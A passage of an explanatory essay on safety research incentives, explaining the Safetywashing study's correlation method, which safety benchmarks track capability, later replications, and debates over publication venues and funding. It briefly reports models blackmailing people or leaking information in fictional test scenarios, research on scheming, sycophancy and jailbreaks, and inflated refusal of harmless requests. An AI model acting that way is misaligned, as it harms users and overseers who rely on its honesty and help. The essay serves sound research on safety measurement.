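If $b = 0.5$, a method that adds 4 points of safety and no capability has a differential gain of 4. A method that adds 6 points of safety and 10 of capability has a gain of only 1, because an ordinary model with 10 more points of capability would be 5 points safer anyway. The pursuit of impact would still favour the second method, because it would rank higher on a safety leaderboard and developers would prefer a method that also makes their models more capable.

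Hendrycks and Mazeika write about improving the ratio of safety to capability, although that ratio is undefined when the capability gain is zero. They use image classifiers to show that safety can improve with little gain in capability. More accurate classifiers generally detect unusual images better, but some methods improve detection without making the classifier much more accurate.

They also answer researchers who say they must advance capabilities to study the safety problems of future systems. They reply that many neglected problems don't require this, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. As in the dispute over RLHF, the second point also supports the other side, because a small externality does little harm if the field will advance capabilities anyway.

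The bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure an externality before it happens. Tests of RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 could not have shown how useful it would be for chatbots. An interpretability finding might help one developer remove a dangerous behaviour and another make training more efficient. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, so researchers shouldn't have to link their work directly to a particular failure. By the same reasoning, safety work can advance capabilities indirectly, and an accuracy test at publication would miss that effect.

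### How the Safetywashing test works

Measuring differential progress also requires a safety score that isn't just another measure of capability. If a score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can train a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety. Critics call this safetywashing, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how many safety benchmarks allow it. The paper develops an earlier proposal by Hendrycks and Mazeika, who are among its twelve authors, so it isn't an independent check on that proposal.

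Ren and colleagues first gave each model a capability score, based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled every benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units. If $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on benchmark $j$, its capability score is

$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}.$$

Principal component analysis sets the weights $w_j$ by finding the combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. If there were only two benchmarks, and scores on them tended to rise together, both weights would be 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on each would score 1.41. For the 26 chat models in the main analysis, this single score accounted for 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks.

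The next step is to rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compare the rankings. If there are $n$ models without ties and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if they are exactly opposite. The table shows five models, with ranks in brackets. Ren and colleagues published the capability scores, but the safety results are invented for illustration.

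| Model | Capability score | Safety test X | Safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 (1) | 72 (1) | 55 (4) |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 (2) | 55 (3) | 70 (2) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 (3) | 60 (2) | 40 (5) |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 (4) | 45 (4) | 85 (1) |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 (5) | 30 (5) | 60 (3) |

On test X, only the second and third models swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. On test Y, the squared differences are 9, 0, 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 26 and give a correlation of −0.3. A developer could raise its score on test X by training a more capable model, but that probably wouldn't raise its score on test Y.

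Five models are far too few for a firm conclusion. Two unrelated rankings of five models would have a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, and one at least as strong as −0.3, in either direction, about 68% of the time. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.39 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Ren and colleagues call correlations below 0.4 low, so some of the benchmarks in that group could still be modestly related to capability.

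### Which benchmarks tracked capability

About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. The average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 0.68, and several safety benchmarks correlated more strongly than that with the capability score. In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
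|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
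| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The way calibration is scored can greatly affect how strongly it correlates with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so a model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds a term for accuracy, which in this simple case is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers the model gets right. It gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24. Across the chat models, calibration measured by the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that leaves this term out.

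Ren and colleagues say that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing because its correlation with capability is negative. That is true when a developer wants to advertise a stronger model. But WMDP correlates with capability as strongly as QuALITY does, only negatively, so a developer could do well on it with a model that knows very little. A low score on sycophancy or a high score on WMDP therefore also needs to be compared with the scores of similarly capable models.

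The paper's claim that intuition is a poor guide to these correlations rests on pairs of plausible arguments for and against each research area, not on predictions made beforehand. Some results are surprising. ANLI, an older test built from examples that had fooled earlier models, had a correlation of 0.82, although people had defended it and the jailbreak tests with similar arguments. But intuition sometimes works, since Ren and colleagues skipped the arguments for WMDP because a negative correlation was obvious.

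### What a high correlation doesn't prove

Correlations between different models can't show what a safety method does to a single model. If a method raises one model's score on TruthfulQA from 50 to 58 and leaves its capability unchanged, the improvement can't come from greater capability, even if scores on the benchmark closely track capability across models. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can hold the model constant, but say researchers often stop doing so. In research on corrupted images, for example, early metrics adjusted for general accuracy, but later work went back to metrics that didn't. That tendency is a good reason to distrust comparisons between companies' new models, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a controlled experiment.

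Capability itself may not raise the scores, either. Developers of the most capable models may also spend more on safety training, and a correlation across released models can't separate the effects of the two.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary by the same team, advises safety researchers to leave highly correlated problems to capabilities researchers, since these problems should shrink as models improve. But a correlation doesn't measure the size or speed of the improvement. If models rose from 40% to 60% on a safety test in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 1, and the best of them would still fail 40% of the time. A commenter on the summary made a similar argument about safetywashing, that no developer can advertise a big advance if all models score within a narrow range, even if the correlation is perfect. The commenter suggested that reporting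 how much the scores vary alongside the correlation would be clearer.

The summary itself lists two limits. A benchmark may correlate with capability only because it fails to measure the danger it was meant to measure. Correlations can also change as models improve. TruthfulQA, for example, seemed less related to scale among weaker models, and the team thinks the correlation for sycophancy may change in the same way.

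### Tests on newer models

The chat models in the 2024 analysis are now old, but later work supports much of the result. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They compared benchmarks with one another instead of with a single capability score. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept. The findings held for models from both before and after October 2024.

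For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also tested whether one underlying ability could predict which questions a model would get right as well as two separate abilities could. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Assuming two abilities instead of one improved the score by only 0.012 for an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark, the same as for two capability benchmarks.

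The clear exception was the benchmarks for refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal of harmless ones. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to be bad at answering harmless ones, and using separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062. These benchmarks measure something other than capability, but a developer can raise a refusal score by making a model refuse more of everything.

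The same data suggest that grading methods may also partly explain why some safety benchmarks look distinct from capability benchmarks. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks graded by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks that shared a concept did.

Results for AI agents, which act by using software tools, are less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. One of these, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation with MMLU of only 0.16, down from 0.85 after the first nine models.

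Wang and colleagues also found that an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks disappeared as they added models. The correlation was −0.64 with 7 models and 0.02 with 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. Testing whether a benchmark correlates with capability therefore requires many more than seven models.

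The link between capability and harmful behaviour also depended on which models were tested. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour. Among 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, though this change could be due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025) similarly reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between users' ratings of a model's general quality and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions.

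*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found that most safety benchmarks whose scores don't track capability also have very low correlations with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. A developer that does well on one of these benchmarks has shown progress on that problem, but this may be little evidence of progress on the others.

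### Academic journals or the Alignment Forum?

Research can reduce risk only if the right people read it, and safety researchers disagree about where to publish. Many post their work on LessWrong, an online community, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, without submitting it to a conference or journal. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 article in the online publication Transformer, sets out both sides of the disagreement.

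Speed is the main argument for separate channels. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when new models appear so often. Researchers who expect human-level AI within a few years may also resent the time formal papers take to write. Overworked peer reviewers in computer science sometimes hand the job to ChatGPT, while the forums offer quick, detailed discussion among people who already know the subject.

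David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has argued for publishing in mainstream venues. In 2023 he listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not doing so: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or they were too busy. None of these is an argument that publishing elsewhere produces better research. The first is also a good reason only if nobody else has anything useful to add.

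According to the publication Transformer, language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with academic venues. Transformer also cites a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the flawed studies of ape language 50 years ago. The paper warns that in both cases a close-knit group of researchers may see what it expects to see.

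Publishing within companies has different problems. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, legal and communications staff looked for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people took on. A former researcher there said the company held claims about AI's benefits to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but they suggest that the pursuit of impact inside a company can discourage some safety findings before anyone can cite them.

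Researchers can often get both speed and recognition by posting a preprint immediately and submitting it to a conference afterwards, as most machine-learning researchers do. This takes some writing time, but it brings outside criticism and puts the work where citation databases and other researchers will find it. Separate channels make more sense for early ideas that have no experiment to review. The case for outside review is much stronger for a method that developers are supposed to adopt, or a claim that a model behaves dangerously.

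The field has neglected the public as well as academic readers, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* complained in 2026. Both articles come from a publication with some stake in the field, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of AI safety.

### Statements, venues, prizes and grants

Conferences could ask authors to describe the likely effects of their work. Few authors seem to do so unprompted, judging by the highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues read. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a form called an X-Risk Sheet, which helps safety researchers analyse how their papers bear on extreme risks. However, authors can easily fill a written statement with good intentions, a weakness it shares with the reproducibility checklists that conferences already use.

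Ren and colleagues' proposal is easier to check. They want everyone who introduces a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, as *PropensityBench* did. This needn't take much computing. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on a high-end GPU to build their collection, but they have released the results, so the developers of a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings.

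A dedicated track at a large conference can reward researchers for examining measurements as well as for raising scores. Ren and colleagues, for example, published their criticism of safety benchmarks in the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, though the paper might have been accepted elsewhere. If a track were solely for safety, other researchers might ignore it. The number of safety papers at general conferences has grown rapidly, which suggests that the field doesn't need a separate track to expand.

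The effect of a prize would depend heavily on what the judges measured. If it went to the highest score on ETHICS, the easiest way to win would be to enter the largest model. Organisers could instead give every team the same model and reward the biggest improvement in safety, after subtracting the part that a gain in capability would explain. This would come much closer to paying for differential progress, but it would exclude theoretical work and any danger that nobody can yet measure.

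Targeted funding addresses the pessimistic argument most directly, because it pays researchers for benefits that go to other people. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to organisations and researchers working on the arrival of transformative AI. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that similar donors support, rose about twentyfold in three years. Funding has evidently helped to create places for people who want to do this work, but it can't explain the whole rise in applications, because public interest in AI also grew greatly over the period.

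Funding can distort research too. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing, since researchers can describe ordinary capabilities work as safety research to suit a funder. A few donors can also steer many researchers towards the same topic. Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and blamed it partly on grantmakers, though he has a competing research agenda.

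None of these figures shows that grants produce differential progress. A funder could learn more by tracking the applicants it narrowly accepted and comparing them with those it narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be otherwise similar. If the funded group produced more safety methods that other people used, and those methods still helped after adjusting for capability, the grants would have produced differential progress, which the pursuit of impact alone does not reliably do.
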